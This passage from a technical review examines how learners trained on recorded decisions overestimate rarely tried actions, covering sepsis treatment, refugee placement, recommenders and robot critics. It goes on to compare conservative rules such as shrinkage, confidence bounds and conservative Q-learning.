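Komorowski and colleagues replied that evaluating the no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it gave higher vasopressor doses than the doctors on average. But the higher doses rule out only the most obvious way it could have benefited. If the method judges each policy on a different group of patients, a policy that gives drugs could still be matched with an unusually healthy group.

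### A count of rare recommendations

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Trajectory Inspection*. For each state, they counted how often doctors had given the treatment that a learned policy recommended. They report that policies commonly select rare, aggressive treatments, and suggest that small samples may be the cause, since their model does not account for sample size. In 99 of 100 states they examined, doctors usually gave no vasopressors. The policy recommended vasopressors in 87 of those states, with a large dose in 49.

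The model's predictions were correspondingly odd. In its simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of patients were still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% in the 8,271 recorded stays with the same outcome.

These recommendations err in the opposite direction from those of Gottesman and colleagues, whose policies undertreated the sickest patients. Confounding by severity makes aggressive treatment look worse than it is, so it cannot easily explain a preference for large doses. Doctors rarely did what either set recommended. This fits the argument from sampling noise, although Ji and colleagues also partly blame the way they prepared the data. Their count shows that many of the overrides favoured rare actions, but not that each one would have harmed a patient, since nobody tried them.

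### Doctors' responses and the effect of dose

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat four real cases on screen. The researchers chose moments when the AI Clinician disagreed with what most doctors had done. Participants decided whether to raise, lower or leave each treatment unchanged. They made the same choice as the system 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not. With only 24 decisions in the second group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Twelve participants accepted some parts of the system's recommendations and rejected others, while seven ignored it. One participant questioned its recommendation to start vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was not low.

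Doctors' disagreement with the system is weak evidence that the system was wrong. In two of the four cases, most senior doctors who had not seen the advice chose what the system recommended. Expert ratings are a more systematic standard. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts scored the possible combinations of doses for each case, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the learner's own estimates. But experts may give low scores to an unfamiliar treatment that would have worked.

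The participants' comments are more useful as evidence about the records. Eleven of the 24 said they would next examine the patient at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The system had no access to the results of such examinations. If doctors routinely act on these results, the records lack part of the reason for each treatment, and regrouping the recorded measurements cannot remove all of the confounding.

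Park, Sivaraman and Perer tested whether the records contain enough information to compare treatments. They trained models on hourly data from 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Including the doses that doctors gave barely improved the predictions. Replacing the true doses with zeros or with doses from other records changed the error by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

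Doctors did vary their treatment. Other models that Park, Sivaraman and Perer trained predicted the doses poorly, especially those of fluids. But the variation had little detectable effect on the patients' condition. If the true differences between treatments are small compared with the noise, regressional Goodhart implies that only a small part of any apparent gain is real. An improvement from 30 to 70 on Gottesman and colleagues' scale is hard to reconcile with this. Still, severity over 18 hours is a different outcome from survival, and Park, Sivaraman and Perer acknowledge that their models may not have used the doses well.

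### Refugee placements that could not be improved

Bastani and colleagues simulated an agency that places refugees in 43 locations, so they knew the true value of every choice. The simulated agency assigned people at random, in proportions taken from real placements, so there was no confounding. A learner trained on 33,000 past placements and then assigned 1,000 new arrivals.

Each person's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the location. Every location had a fixed number of places and filled them all. Moving someone to a better location therefore moved someone else to a worse one, so the expected employment rate was the same under every assignment.

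The learner nevertheless predicted a gain of around 60%, which would raise the employment rate from 34% to 54%, when it used the same type of model as an earlier study of real refugees. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains here, but larger ones under other settings. Bastani and colleagues also evaluated the assignments with models trained on resampled records. This removed most of the bias for one type of model, some for another, and none for the third, which was the most stable.

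A method that used only recorded outcomes had no such bias, but it was very noisy because few of the agency's placements matched the learner's. With 43 equally large locations, about 23 of the 1,000 placements would match.

The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that a learner can predict large gains where none exist, but they did not measure whether these false gains came from rarely used pairings of people and places. They set the true probabilities themselves, so they could have broken down the gains by how often the agency had made each pairing, but they report only totals. Rare pairings are a plausible source, because an average location has about 770 of the 33,000 records, and a nationality that makes up 1% of arrivals has about eight of those.

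In Bastani and colleagues' literature survey, 53 of 55 papers used a model's predictions to evaluate that model's own recommendations, which leaves their results open to this error. Bastani and colleagues started with 875 articles published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024, used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and then read 111 papers in full. Of the 53, 24 concerned revenue management and 16 healthcare. Nineteen defended their results by showing that the gains were stable across subsets of the data, but the simulated false gains were stable too. Nine papers gave confidence intervals, but none of these accounted for the policy having been chosen for its high estimate. The survey covers only one journal and does not establish how many of the reported gains were false.

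### A check on real placements

The real refugee results have held up better than the simulation might suggest. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-estimated them in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, using recorded outcomes from a large American resettlement agency, whose past placements had been close to random. The table shows some of their estimates of the gain in employment, in percentage points above a starting rate of about 34%, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Pooled" means they treated all locations with less than 1% of placements as one location.

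| Records | Model's prediction | Prediction corrected by outcomes | Outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| Original study, pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Updated data | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Updated data, pooled | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |

Bansak and colleagues report 30 estimates that use recorded outcomes, across all their variants. All 30 are positive, though six of the intervals include zero and a seventh has zero as its lower limit. The model's own prediction was higher than the corrected one in only three of ten comparisons. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results.

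The evidence supports a real gain, but its size is uncertain. For the original study, the interval around the corrected estimate runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain almost twice the model's prediction, so the prediction could still be several points too high. The 30 estimates reuse many of the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 30 separate studies.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that their regularized models understated how much the right location matters to each person, which would have offset the optimism from selection. In Bastani and colleagues' ridge simulation, regularization made a benefit appear where none existed. The two accounts are compatible. If some people really do better in certain places, pulling the predictions together makes the gain look smaller than it is, but the simulation had no real gain.

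The pooled rows come closest to testing whether rarely used locations cause the gap between the model's prediction and the recorded outcomes. If the model had greatly overrated small locations, pooling them should narrow that gap. In the original data, pooling lowered the prediction slightly and raised both estimates based on outcomes, as we would expect if some placements in small locations had turned out badly. In the updated data, pooling lowered all three. These changes are much smaller than the confidence intervals, so they don't settle the question.

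### Recommender systems

Online services keep similar records, in which an existing recommender system is the demonstrator and the outcomes are users' responses. Jeunen and Goethals (2021) studied learners trained on such logs and identified the optimizer's curse as a cause of the learners' errors. According to *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023), Jeunen and Goethals trained models of expected reward on datasets generated under a range of conditions. They then compared two kinds of policy, one that chose the item with the highest estimate and one that first subtracted a margin for uncertainty. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) reports that subtracting the margin robustly increased recommendation performance.

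This is some evidence that the mistakes involved poorly supported items. Subtracting the same margin from every item's estimate would leave the ranking unchanged, so the correction can help only by demoting items with more uncertain estimates, which are usually those with less relevant data. However, Jeunen and Goethals tuned the size of the margin. A margin of zero gives the ordinary rule, so tuning would favour the cautious policy even if caution made little difference.

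## Evidence from robot learning and simulated tasks

In a simulator, researchers can let a learner act and count how often it succeeds, which they can't do with hospital records. Several robotics papers from 2026 describe such tests with a critic that alters a cloned policy's actions. One reports that the critic ruined a good policy, while others report gains from letting a critic depart from the recorded actions.

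### More candidates, fewer successes

The simplest way to let a critic override a cloned policy is best-of-N selection. The policy proposes N actions, the critic scores them, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. When N is 1, the robot follows the policy regardless of the critic's score.

Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, tried this with MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. MolmoAct2 had learned from demonstrations of LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The test used LIBERO-Pro, which repeats LIBERO's four task suites under five visual conditions. Each action was a sequence of ten movements.

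For each task, Kim and colleagues trained a critic on the policy's own attempts and then froze it. The critic is a set of ten networks, and its score is the average of their outputs minus half the standard deviation, so actions on which the networks disagree already score lower. The table gives success rates, followed by the critic's predicted advantage for the chosen action.

| Suite | Policy alone | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Predicted advantage (4, 8, 16 candidates) |
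|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

The predicted advantage is the chosen candidate's score minus the average score of all the candidates. It is a form of apparent gain that uses the average score of the policy's proposals as the baseline instead of the demonstrated action's score.

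The rise in predicted advantage is weak evidence of error, because the highest of 16 scores will lie further above the average than the highest of four even if every score is correct. If the scores were normally distributed, the advantage would grow by a factor of 1.7 from four candidates to 16. In the four suites it grew by factors of 1.6 to 2.0.

The success rates are much stronger evidence. If the critic had scored the candidates at random, the robot would have executed an ordinary proposal and succeeded about as often as the policy alone. It succeeded less often, so the critic's ranking was worse than random. Kim and colleagues checked that they had loaded the right critic, that higher scores were meant to indicate better actions, and that the candidates were independent samples.

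### Were the chosen actions unusual?

Kim and colleagues' explanation is essentially the optimizer's curse. They argue that choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate actions favours low-density ones, which the policy seldom proposes, when the critic happens to overestimate them. But they inferred from the collapse that the chosen actions were novel, and did not measure the actions' density or their distance from the recorded ones.

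Rare proposals can explain only part of the drop in success. An action that makes up 1% of the policy's proposals appears among four candidates 3.9% of the time, so best-of-four can't choose it more often than that. Suppose that each proposal either ruins the episode or does no harm, and that the critic picks a ruinous one whenever it can. An episode then succeeds only if all four candidates are harmless at every step, which happens with probability $p^4$ if the policy alone succeeds with probability $p$. Under the unaltered visual condition, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 97.2% of episodes, so best-of-four should have succeeded in at least $0.972^4$, or 89%, but it succeeded in 8.2%.

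Most of the damage therefore probably came from choices that would have done little harm if the policy had then carried on normally. Slightly wrong movements may have added up or taken the robot into situations absent from the demonstrations. There, every action is novel, even those the policy often proposes. A fault in the code could also produce this pattern, although the checks by Kim and colleagues cover the most obvious faults.

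The success rates also do not directly measure the critic's error for any single action. The critic estimates how well an action turns out if the unaided policy takes over afterwards, but the robot chose the highest-scored candidate at every step.

Kim and colleagues tested the critics' quality over 1,200 episodes of the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. The critics gave higher values to successful episodes than to failed ones, and the values rose as successful episodes progressed. A critic can pass this test by telling good situations from bad ones, even if it ranks the actions within each situation badly.

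Best-of-N did not collapse with the other two policies in the paper. With SmolVLA, a smaller model, it changed success rates on the standard LIBERO suites by between −0.4 and +1.4 percentage points. With a model called π0.5, it raised success on a set of simulated household tasks from 44.0% to 45.6%. These figures slightly overstate best-of-N's performance because Kim and colleagues report the best of the three values of N for each suite.

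The critic for MolmoAct2 also helped somewhat when it had less influence. Kim and colleagues' own method trains a small network to nudge the policy's actions in the direction that raises the critic's score, instead of choosing among finished actions. On LIBERO-Pro, the method improved on the policy by about one point. On a real robot arm, with critics trained on that arm's attempts, the method succeeded in 84.0% of 75 episodes, compared with 66.7% for the policy alone.

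### Distance from the recorded actions

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how unusual the resulting actions were. Their policies start from random noise and refine it into an action in ten steps. At each step, a program can push the unfinished action in the direction that raises the critic's score, but the critic was trained only on finished actions.

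An earlier method, QFQL, uses the critic to score the half-finished action directly. Zhou and colleagues' method, QGF, first estimates the finished action in a single step, then uses the critic's score of that estimate to choose which direction to push the half-finished action. A third method, BPTT, traces the effect of each push through all the remaining steps, which is slower and very sensitive to small changes in the action.

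Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on 20 simulated manipulation tasks, using datasets of 100 million recorded steps and the same critic for every method. QFQL reached the highest critic scores, higher even than best-of-N selection. Its actions were also the furthest from the nearest recorded action among the methods guided by the critic's gradient. They conclude that QFQL exploits the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions.

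The table gives average success rates over the five tasks in each environment.

| Environment | QFQL | QGF | BPTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 50.3% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| Four cubes | 3.9% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| Puzzle | 33.9% | 47.6% | 18.3% |
| Scene | 86.9% | 87.0% | 68.3% |
| Average | 43.8% | 52.9% | 38.9% |

QFQL's actions had the highest scores and were the farthest from the data, and it performed about nine points worse than QGF on average. But it matched QGF in the scene environment, and it beat BPTT overall, even though BPTT's actions had lower scores and stayed closer to the data. In a separate test on five harder environments, QFQL beat QGF on the easiest one. Distance from the data was therefore a warning sign in these experiments but a poor predictor of which method would do worst.

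The distances are also averages for each method, so they do not show whether QFQL's most unusual actions were the ones that failed. Because Zhou and colleagues describe a distance between actions only, the nearest recorded action may come from a different situation. A movement that is common elsewhere in the records but new in the current situation would then count as familiar.

The comparison leaves out the unguided policy, so it can't show how many departures were worse than the clone's action would have been. Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues addresses that question more directly by varying the strength of the critic's guidance. In most environments, stronger guidance greatly improved success, but too much reduced it. They attribute the drop to actions leaving the region that the data support.

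### Why best-of-N worked in one study and failed in the other

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, extra candidates helped. Best-of-four did worse than QGF, but best-of-16 did as well or slightly better. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments with MolmoAct2, using 16 candidates reduced successes to almost none.

The amount of training is one likely reason. Zhou and colleagues trained their critics for 500,000 steps on very large datasets that contain both good and poor actions. Kim and colleagues trained each critic for 10,000 steps on one policy's attempts at one task, and they attribute the collapse to the limits of those data. Zhou and colleagues also trained critics on half or a quarter of their data while leaving the policy unchanged, and performance fell on some tasks. This gives the explanation some support, but the test used QGF instead of best-of-N, and a quarter of the data was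 still 25 million steps.

The two papers show that best-of-N can fail completely and that it can work well, but they do not identify what made the difference. Training alone does not explain why best-of-N did not fail with SmolVLA, since Kim and colleagues trained its critics by the same recipe. The strength of the policy doesn't explain it either. On the Object suite, best-of-N raised SmolVLA's success rate from 89.6% to 90.6%, while on altered versions of the same suite it lowered MolmoAct2's from 83.0% to 1.0%. The length of the actions also doesn't explain it, because the critic for π0.5 scored 50 movements at a time and the critic for MolmoAct2 scored only ten.

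More data does not always fix the errors of a learner that acts on its highest estimate. In a tabular comparison in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), plain fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly refits its estimates to bootstrapped targets, scored 24.7%. Conservative methods, which hold down the estimates of poorly supported actions, scored about 92%. The plain method failed at every level of coverage, but it should have improved with coverage if too few trials had been the only cause. Repeated bootstrapping is another possible cause, since it also produced growing errors in Park and colleagues' combination lock, where the records covered every action.

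### Unfamiliar actions that help

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalization* that a learner loses something by avoiding all unfamiliar actions, because some of them are beneficial. They built DOSER, a system that sorts unfamiliar actions into beneficial and detrimental ones.

DOSER trains a model to remove noise from recorded actions. To test a new action, it adds noise and has the model restore the original. A large restoration error marks the action as unfamiliar. A second model then predicts the situation the action would lead to. DOSER labels the action beneficial if that situation looks familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the situation the best familiar action would lead to. To find the best familiar action, DOSER samples ten actions from a model of the demonstrator and takes the one with the highest score.

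During training, DOSER pulls the critic's scores for detrimental actions toward the lowest possible value. It gives beneficial actions a bonus equal to the estimated difference in value between the two predicted situations.

High critic scores for unfamiliar actions are therefore no evidence that DOSER's labels are right. The training raises those scores, and an action that the system had overestimated would also score highly. The labels depend on learned estimates of the next situation and its value, and either estimate may be wrong for an action that nobody has tried. Wang and colleagues report that too large a bonus leads to overestimation and disrupts learning.

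The rewards the trained policies earned in the simulator are better evidence, because they do not depend on the critic. Wang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions on nine datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Treatment of unfamiliar actions | Average score over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Penalise all of them | 91.6 |
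| Penalise only the detrimental ones | 92.1 |
| Also give the beneficial ones a bonus | 93.2 |

The full system beat the uniform penalty on all nine datasets, by 4.2 points at most. Many of the individual differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, but chance alone would favour the full system on all nine only once in 512 times. Sorting without the bonus lowered the score on three of the nine. All three versions used the same settings, so if Wang and colleagues tuned those settings for the full system, the comparison favours it.

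DOSER averaged 93.2, barely above the 93.0 of the next best published method in the comparison. Its lead was larger on human recordings of a simulated hand turning a pen, where it scored 87.8 and the next best method scored 73.9, although DOSER's score varied by about 15 points between runs.

Wang and colleagues found that narrow datasets needed a stronger penalty, while varied datasets did better with a weaker one. The largest gain over the uniform penalty came from a varied dataset of mostly mediocre behaviour. This fits the earlier calculation that overrides help more when the demonstrator is easy to beat and has tried more alternatives. But the scores measure the whole training method, not how often the label "beneficial" was correct.

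Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, also object to penalising all unseen actions equally, and they report much larger gains. Their critic is trained to score a recorded action from a successful attempt above a slightly altered version, which should in turn score above a heavily altered version, and that above a random action. In three simulated tasks, the learner started from 200 attempts by a cloned policy, most of them failures in two of the tasks. It finished 9.5, 64.3 and 40.7 percentage points ahead of the best competing method.

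However, the learner also practised for 800 further episodes in the simulator, so these results say little about a learner confined to its records.

Choi and Xu then tested cube stacking on a real arm, after longer practice in simulation. The cloned policy succeeded in 43.1% of 72 trials and the RankQ policy in 88.9%. A policy trained with Cal-QL, which does penalise unseen actions uniformly, succeeded in 84.7%. RankQ had 64 successes and Cal-QL had 61, a difference that could easily be chance.

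The RankQ policy in that comparison came from partway through training. By the end, the learner had learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height, which worked in the simulator because simulated cubes hardly bounced. Real cubes bounced, and the fully trained policy succeeded in 84.7% of trials, though it was the fastest of the four policies tested.

RankQ ranks actions on the assumption that those close to a successful action are usually better than distant ones. Its results therefore support distinguishing between unfamiliar actions, but not trusting those far from any action that has worked.

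To test directly whether wrongful overrides concentrate on novel actions, a study would have to record the critic's score, the novelty and the true outcome for each action. Zhou and colleagues come closest: they measured all three, but only as averages for each method.

| Study | Inflated score | Novelty of the chosen actions | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Predicted advantage rose with the number of candidates; error of single scores not measured | Inferred | Success fell from 75% to 4% with four candidates and 0.2% with 16 |
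| Zhou and colleagues | Highest scores for QFQL; overestimation inferred from its lower success | Measured as distance to the nearest recorded action; largest for QFQL | 44% success for QFQL, 53% for QGF |
| Wang and colleagues | Training itself raises or lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions | Estimated from restoration error, to sort actions during training | Average score of 93.2, against 91.6 with a uniform penalty |
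| Choi and Xu | Training itself ranks altered actions below successful ones | Set by how much noise the training adds to successful actions | 64 of 72 real trials succeeded, against 61 with a uniform penalty, both after practice |

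## Rules that restrict overrides to well-supported actions

A learner can correct its estimates, or require stronger evidence for actions with few trials, before it overrides its demonstrator in favor of an action with a higher estimate. Every rule of this kind prevents some mistaken overrides but also blocks some improvements.

The rules can be compared using the earlier example, in which single outcomes have a standard deviation of $s=1$, the learner knows that the demonstrated action is worth 0, and the alternative is worth −0.5. A learner that always chooses the action with the higher average wrongly overrides the demonstration in 31% of datasets if the alternative has one trial, and in 5.7% if it has ten.

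### Shrinkage toward a prior

Shrinkage moves each average toward a prior expectation. It is the earlier correction for regressional Goodhart, with a weight that depends on the number of trials. Suppose the true values of alternatives follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, called the prior. After $n$ trials with average $\bar x$, the expected true value, called the posterior mean, is

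$$\tilde Q = w\,\bar x+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+s^2/\tau^2}.$$

Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) use a more general form of this formula in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*. They point out that an action with no trials keeps its prior unchanged.

With a prior centred on the demonstrated action's value ($m=0$) and $\tau=0.5$, the weight $w$ is 0.2 after one trial and 0.71 after ten. This prior reduces the average apparent gain of a wrongful override from 0.64 to 0.13 for an action with one trial, and from 0.13 to 0.10 for an action with ten. But the learner overrides exactly as often as before, because a fraction of a positive average is still positive. The prior also changes little when there are two alternatives, one with one trial and the other with ten. The learner still makes a wrongful override in 35% of datasets, and the action with one trial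 accounts for 87% of them instead of 88%.

Preventing wrongful overrides requires a prior under which alternatives are, on average, worse than the demonstrated action. With $m=-0.5$ and $\tau=0.5$, the posterior mean is above 0 only if the average is above $2/n$. A single trial must come out above 2, which happens in 0.6% of datasets. Ten trials must average more than 0.2, which happens in 1.3%. The risk peaks at 2.3% with four trials, so the rarest actions no longer carry the highest risk. With fewer trials the estimate stays close to the prior, and with more the average is accurate.

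The same prior also makes the learner reject some good alternatives. If the alternative is better by 0.5, the learner accepts it 6.7% of the time after one trial and 83% after ten. The direction of the shrinkage matters because pulling every estimate toward one neutral value, as in the slippery block example, encourages wrongful overrides wherever the demonstrator does worse than that value.

### Lower confidence bounds

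A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a margin that grows as data get scarcer. In the example, the learner overrides only if

$$\bar x-k\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}>0 .$$

With $k=1.645$, the bound for a given action is above its true value in 5% of datasets. The probability of a wrongful override becomes $\Phi(-k-d\sqrt n/s)$, where $d=0.5$ is the gap between the two actions. This probability is 1.6% after one trial and 0.06% after ten.

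This margin makes wrongful overrides much rarer, but they still concentrate on novel actions. If a learner meets alternatives with one trial and with ten trials equally often, 96% of its remaining wrongful overrides favour those with one trial, up from 84% without the margin. But the learner also misses many real improvements. It accepts an alternative that is truly better by 0.5 only 13% of the time after one trial and 47% after ten.

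When outcomes are successes and failures, the learner can compute a margin without knowing the noise level. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* gives two ways to do so for the items in a recommended list. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1. With a chance $\delta$ that the bound is too high, it is

$$\bar x-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

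The Bayesian bound starts from a prior over success rates, updates it with the recorded successes and failures, and takes a low percentile of the updated distribution. Suppose the grasp from above succeeded in both of its two trials. At the 5% level, Hoeffding's bound is 13%, and the Bayesian bound is 37% if the prior treats all success rates as equally likely. Both are far below the side grasp's 80%, so the learner keeps the side grasp. To overtake it, the grasp from above would need 38 successes in a row under Hoeffding's bound and 13 under the Bayesian bound. The same paper prefers the Bayesian bound when a good prior is available and Hoeffding's when the prior is unknown or poorly estimated.

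The margin has to differ between actions. Buckman and colleagues note that subtracting the same constant from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. This can happen by accident when the demonstrated action also has few trials. If both actions in the example have one trial, the subtractions of 1.645 cancel out and the learner wrongly overrides 36% of the time. Applying the margin to the difference between the two averages, which has a standard error of $\sqrt2$, lowers this to 2.3%. A learner that should favour its demonstrator when in doubt therefore needs a bound on the gain from overriding, which separate bounds on the two actions do not provide.

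The margin must also grow with the number of alternatives. With ten alternatives, each tried once, the learner wrongly overrides in 15% of datasets even with a margin of 1.645 standard errors. The usual remedy, which the learning-to-rank paper also uses, is to divide the permitted error among the actions. Allowing each of the ten bounds a 0.5% chance of being too high, instead of 5%, raises $k$ to 2.576 and lowers the rate of wrong overrides to 1%. But if an alternative is truly better by 0.5 and has been tried ten times, the learner then accepts it only 16% of the time.

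### A minimum number of trials

A simpler rule ignores averages that rest on too few trials. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, the method of Laroche and colleagues, copies the demonstrator wherever an action's count is below a threshold. In the example, the learner overrides only if

$$n\ge N_{\min}\quad\text{and}\quad \bar x>0 .$$

With a threshold of five trials, the learner never overrides in favour of an alternative with one trial, but an alternative with ten trials still causes a wrongful override in 5.7% of datasets. The rate is highest, at 13%, for alternatives with exactly five trials, which only just qualify.

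| Rule | Wrongful override, one trial | Wrongful override, ten trials | Accepts a better action, one trial | Accepts a better action, ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 31% | 5.7% | 69% | 94% |
| Shrinkage, prior mean −0.5 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 6.7% | 83% |
| Lower confidence bound | 1.6% | 0.06% | 13% | 47% |
| At least five trials | 0% | 5.7% | 0% | 94% |

A count is easy to check and needs no estimate of the noise, but because it ignores noise, it is a poor guide when some actions have much noisier outcomes than others.

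### Penalties during training

Counting trials is hardly possible when an action is a list of continuous quantities, because almost no movement occurs twice. Many robot learners therefore build the caution into the critic's training. One of the best-known methods, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty to the usual loss. In the form that Choi and Xu give, the critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+L_{TD},$$

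where $\mathcal D$ is the set of records, $\pi$ is the learner's policy, and $L_{TD}$ is half the average squared difference between the estimates and their training targets. The first term lowers the scores of actions that the policy takes. The second raises the scores of recorded actions.

The running example shows how large the penalty is. There is only one situation and no later step, so the training target is the recorded outcome. Let $\rho(a)$ be the action's share of the records and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the policy takes it. If the critic is a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

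$$\hat Q(a)=\bar x_a-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}-1\right).$$

A policy that always takes the alternative will keep doing so only if the alternative's average is above $\alpha/\rho(a)$. If the demonstrated action has 100 records and $\alpha=0.02$, the average must be above 2.02 after one trial and above 0.22 after ten. These thresholds are nearly the same as those from the prior with mean −0.5, so this penalty works much like a prior belief that unfamiliar actions are bad.

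But if the average is positive but below the threshold, the penalty lowers the estimated value of whichever action the policy favours, and the policy settles on a mixture of the two actions. Averaged over datasets, the learner takes the worse action about 10% of the time after one trial and 3% after ten, compared with 31% and 5.7% without the penalty.

The penalty depends on an action's share of the records and does not shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose the alternative is better by 0.5 and makes up one record in 101. Unlimited data would be enough to determine both values exactly, yet the learner would still take the better action only about a quarter of the time. Buckman and colleagues raise this objection to methods that penalise departures from the recorded behaviour, and they count conservative Q-learning among them. Engineers could reduce $\alpha$ as data accumulate, but Buckman and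 colleagues reply that a principled schedule would need a measure of uncertainty, and engineers could then penalise the uncertainty directly.

For an action that never occurs in the records, nothing in the loss of a table would stop its score from falling indefinitely. Choi and Xu report that very low scores produce steep gradients that destabilise the policy, and that a learner which later practises needs many updates to unlearn them. A successor called Cal-QL replaces $\hat Q(s,a)$ in the first term with

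$$\max\big(\hat Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s)\big),$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, such as the demonstrator's. Once a score falls below this floor, the penalty stops pushing it down. This makes little difference to a learner that never practises, since a score just below the demonstrated action's prevents an override as well as a very low one does.

Choi and Xu's main objection applies to both methods. The penalty favours recorded actions over the policy's actions even if the recorded ones failed. In two of their simulated tasks, about 80% of the recorded attempts were failures, so the penalty was mostly protecting bad actions. Their own method, RankQ, instead imposes the ordering described earlier around each action $a$ from a successful attempt:

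$$\hat Q(s,a)>\hat Q(s,a+\epsilon)>\hat Q(s,a+2\epsilon)>\hat Q(s,a_{\text{random}}),$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. A successful action must also outrank an action copied from an unrelated situation, while an action from a failed attempt only has to outrank a random one. The pressure fades once the scores are in order, and the ordinary training loss can correct a wrong ordering where there are records.

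The running example has no measure of distance between actions, so RankQ's effect on it depends on the alternative action. RankQ lowers the alternative's score less if it is a slightly altered version of a successful action than if it is random. On seven standard simulated tasks that allowed practice after training on records, only conservative Q-learning, Cal-QL and RankQ had some success on every task. RankQ did clearly better than its competitors on the largest mazes and about as well as the strongest of them elsewhere. Its advantage was larger in Choi and Xu's robot-arm simulations.

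### Imitation weighted by confidence

In September 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed replacing the Q-filter's yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1. They train several critics, and use the mean $\hat Q$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the critics' scores for each action. In one version, the weight is the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better:

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat Q(s,a_D)-\hat Q(s,\pi(s))}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_D^2+\hat\sigma_\pi^2}}\right).$$

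In the example, suppose the alternative's average is ahead by the typical amount for a wrongful override. The Q-filter would give the demonstration no weight, while the formula gives it a weight of 0.26 after one trial and 0.33 after ten. The weight is lower after one trial because the lucky result is further ahead, even in standard errors. The critic still pulls the policy toward the alternative, so a weight of this size slows a wrongful override but may not stop it.

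The other version uses the weight $e^{A/\beta}-1$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $A$ is the demonstrated action's lead in average score and $\beta$ is proportional to the spread of the critics' scores. If the demonstrated action is behind, $A$ is negative and the weight is zero, so this version stops imitating under the same condition as a Q-filter that uses the critics' average score. It differs from the filter only when the demonstrated action's lead is small relative to that spread, and then it imitates less.

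Zhu and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks. On block stacking, it succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 6.4% for an existing method after the same amount of practice. However, these learners practise while they train, so they can discover from experience that an action is bad. The result does not show how many wrongful overrides the weights prevented, or how well the method would work with fixed records.

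### Worst-case guarantees

Buckman and colleagues explain mathematically why caution about uncertain actions helps. Suppose each action's estimate lies within a margin $u_i$ of its true value $Q_i$, and the learner picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_i-\lambda u_i$. A plain maximizer has $\lambda=0$, and a fully pessimistic learner has $\lambda=1$. For a single decision, with $j$ as the best action, their bound on the learner's loss becomes

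$$\min_i\big[(Q_j-Q_i)+(1+\lambda)\,u_i\big]+(1-\lambda)\max_i u_i .$$

For the plain maximizer, one badly understood action can make the guarantee worthless, as in the earlier bound. At $\lambda=1$ the last term disappears, and the guarantee is useful as long as at least one good action has a small margin.

In the example, the demonstrated action has a margin of 0, and an alternative with one trial has a margin of 1.645. If the alternative is worse, the plain maximizer loses at most 1.645 and the pessimist loses nothing. If the alternative is better by 0.5, the pessimist loses at most 0.5 by missing that improvement. With a hundred trials, the alternative's margin shrinks to 0.16 and the pessimist's maximum loss to 0.33. These bounds assume that the margins are correct.

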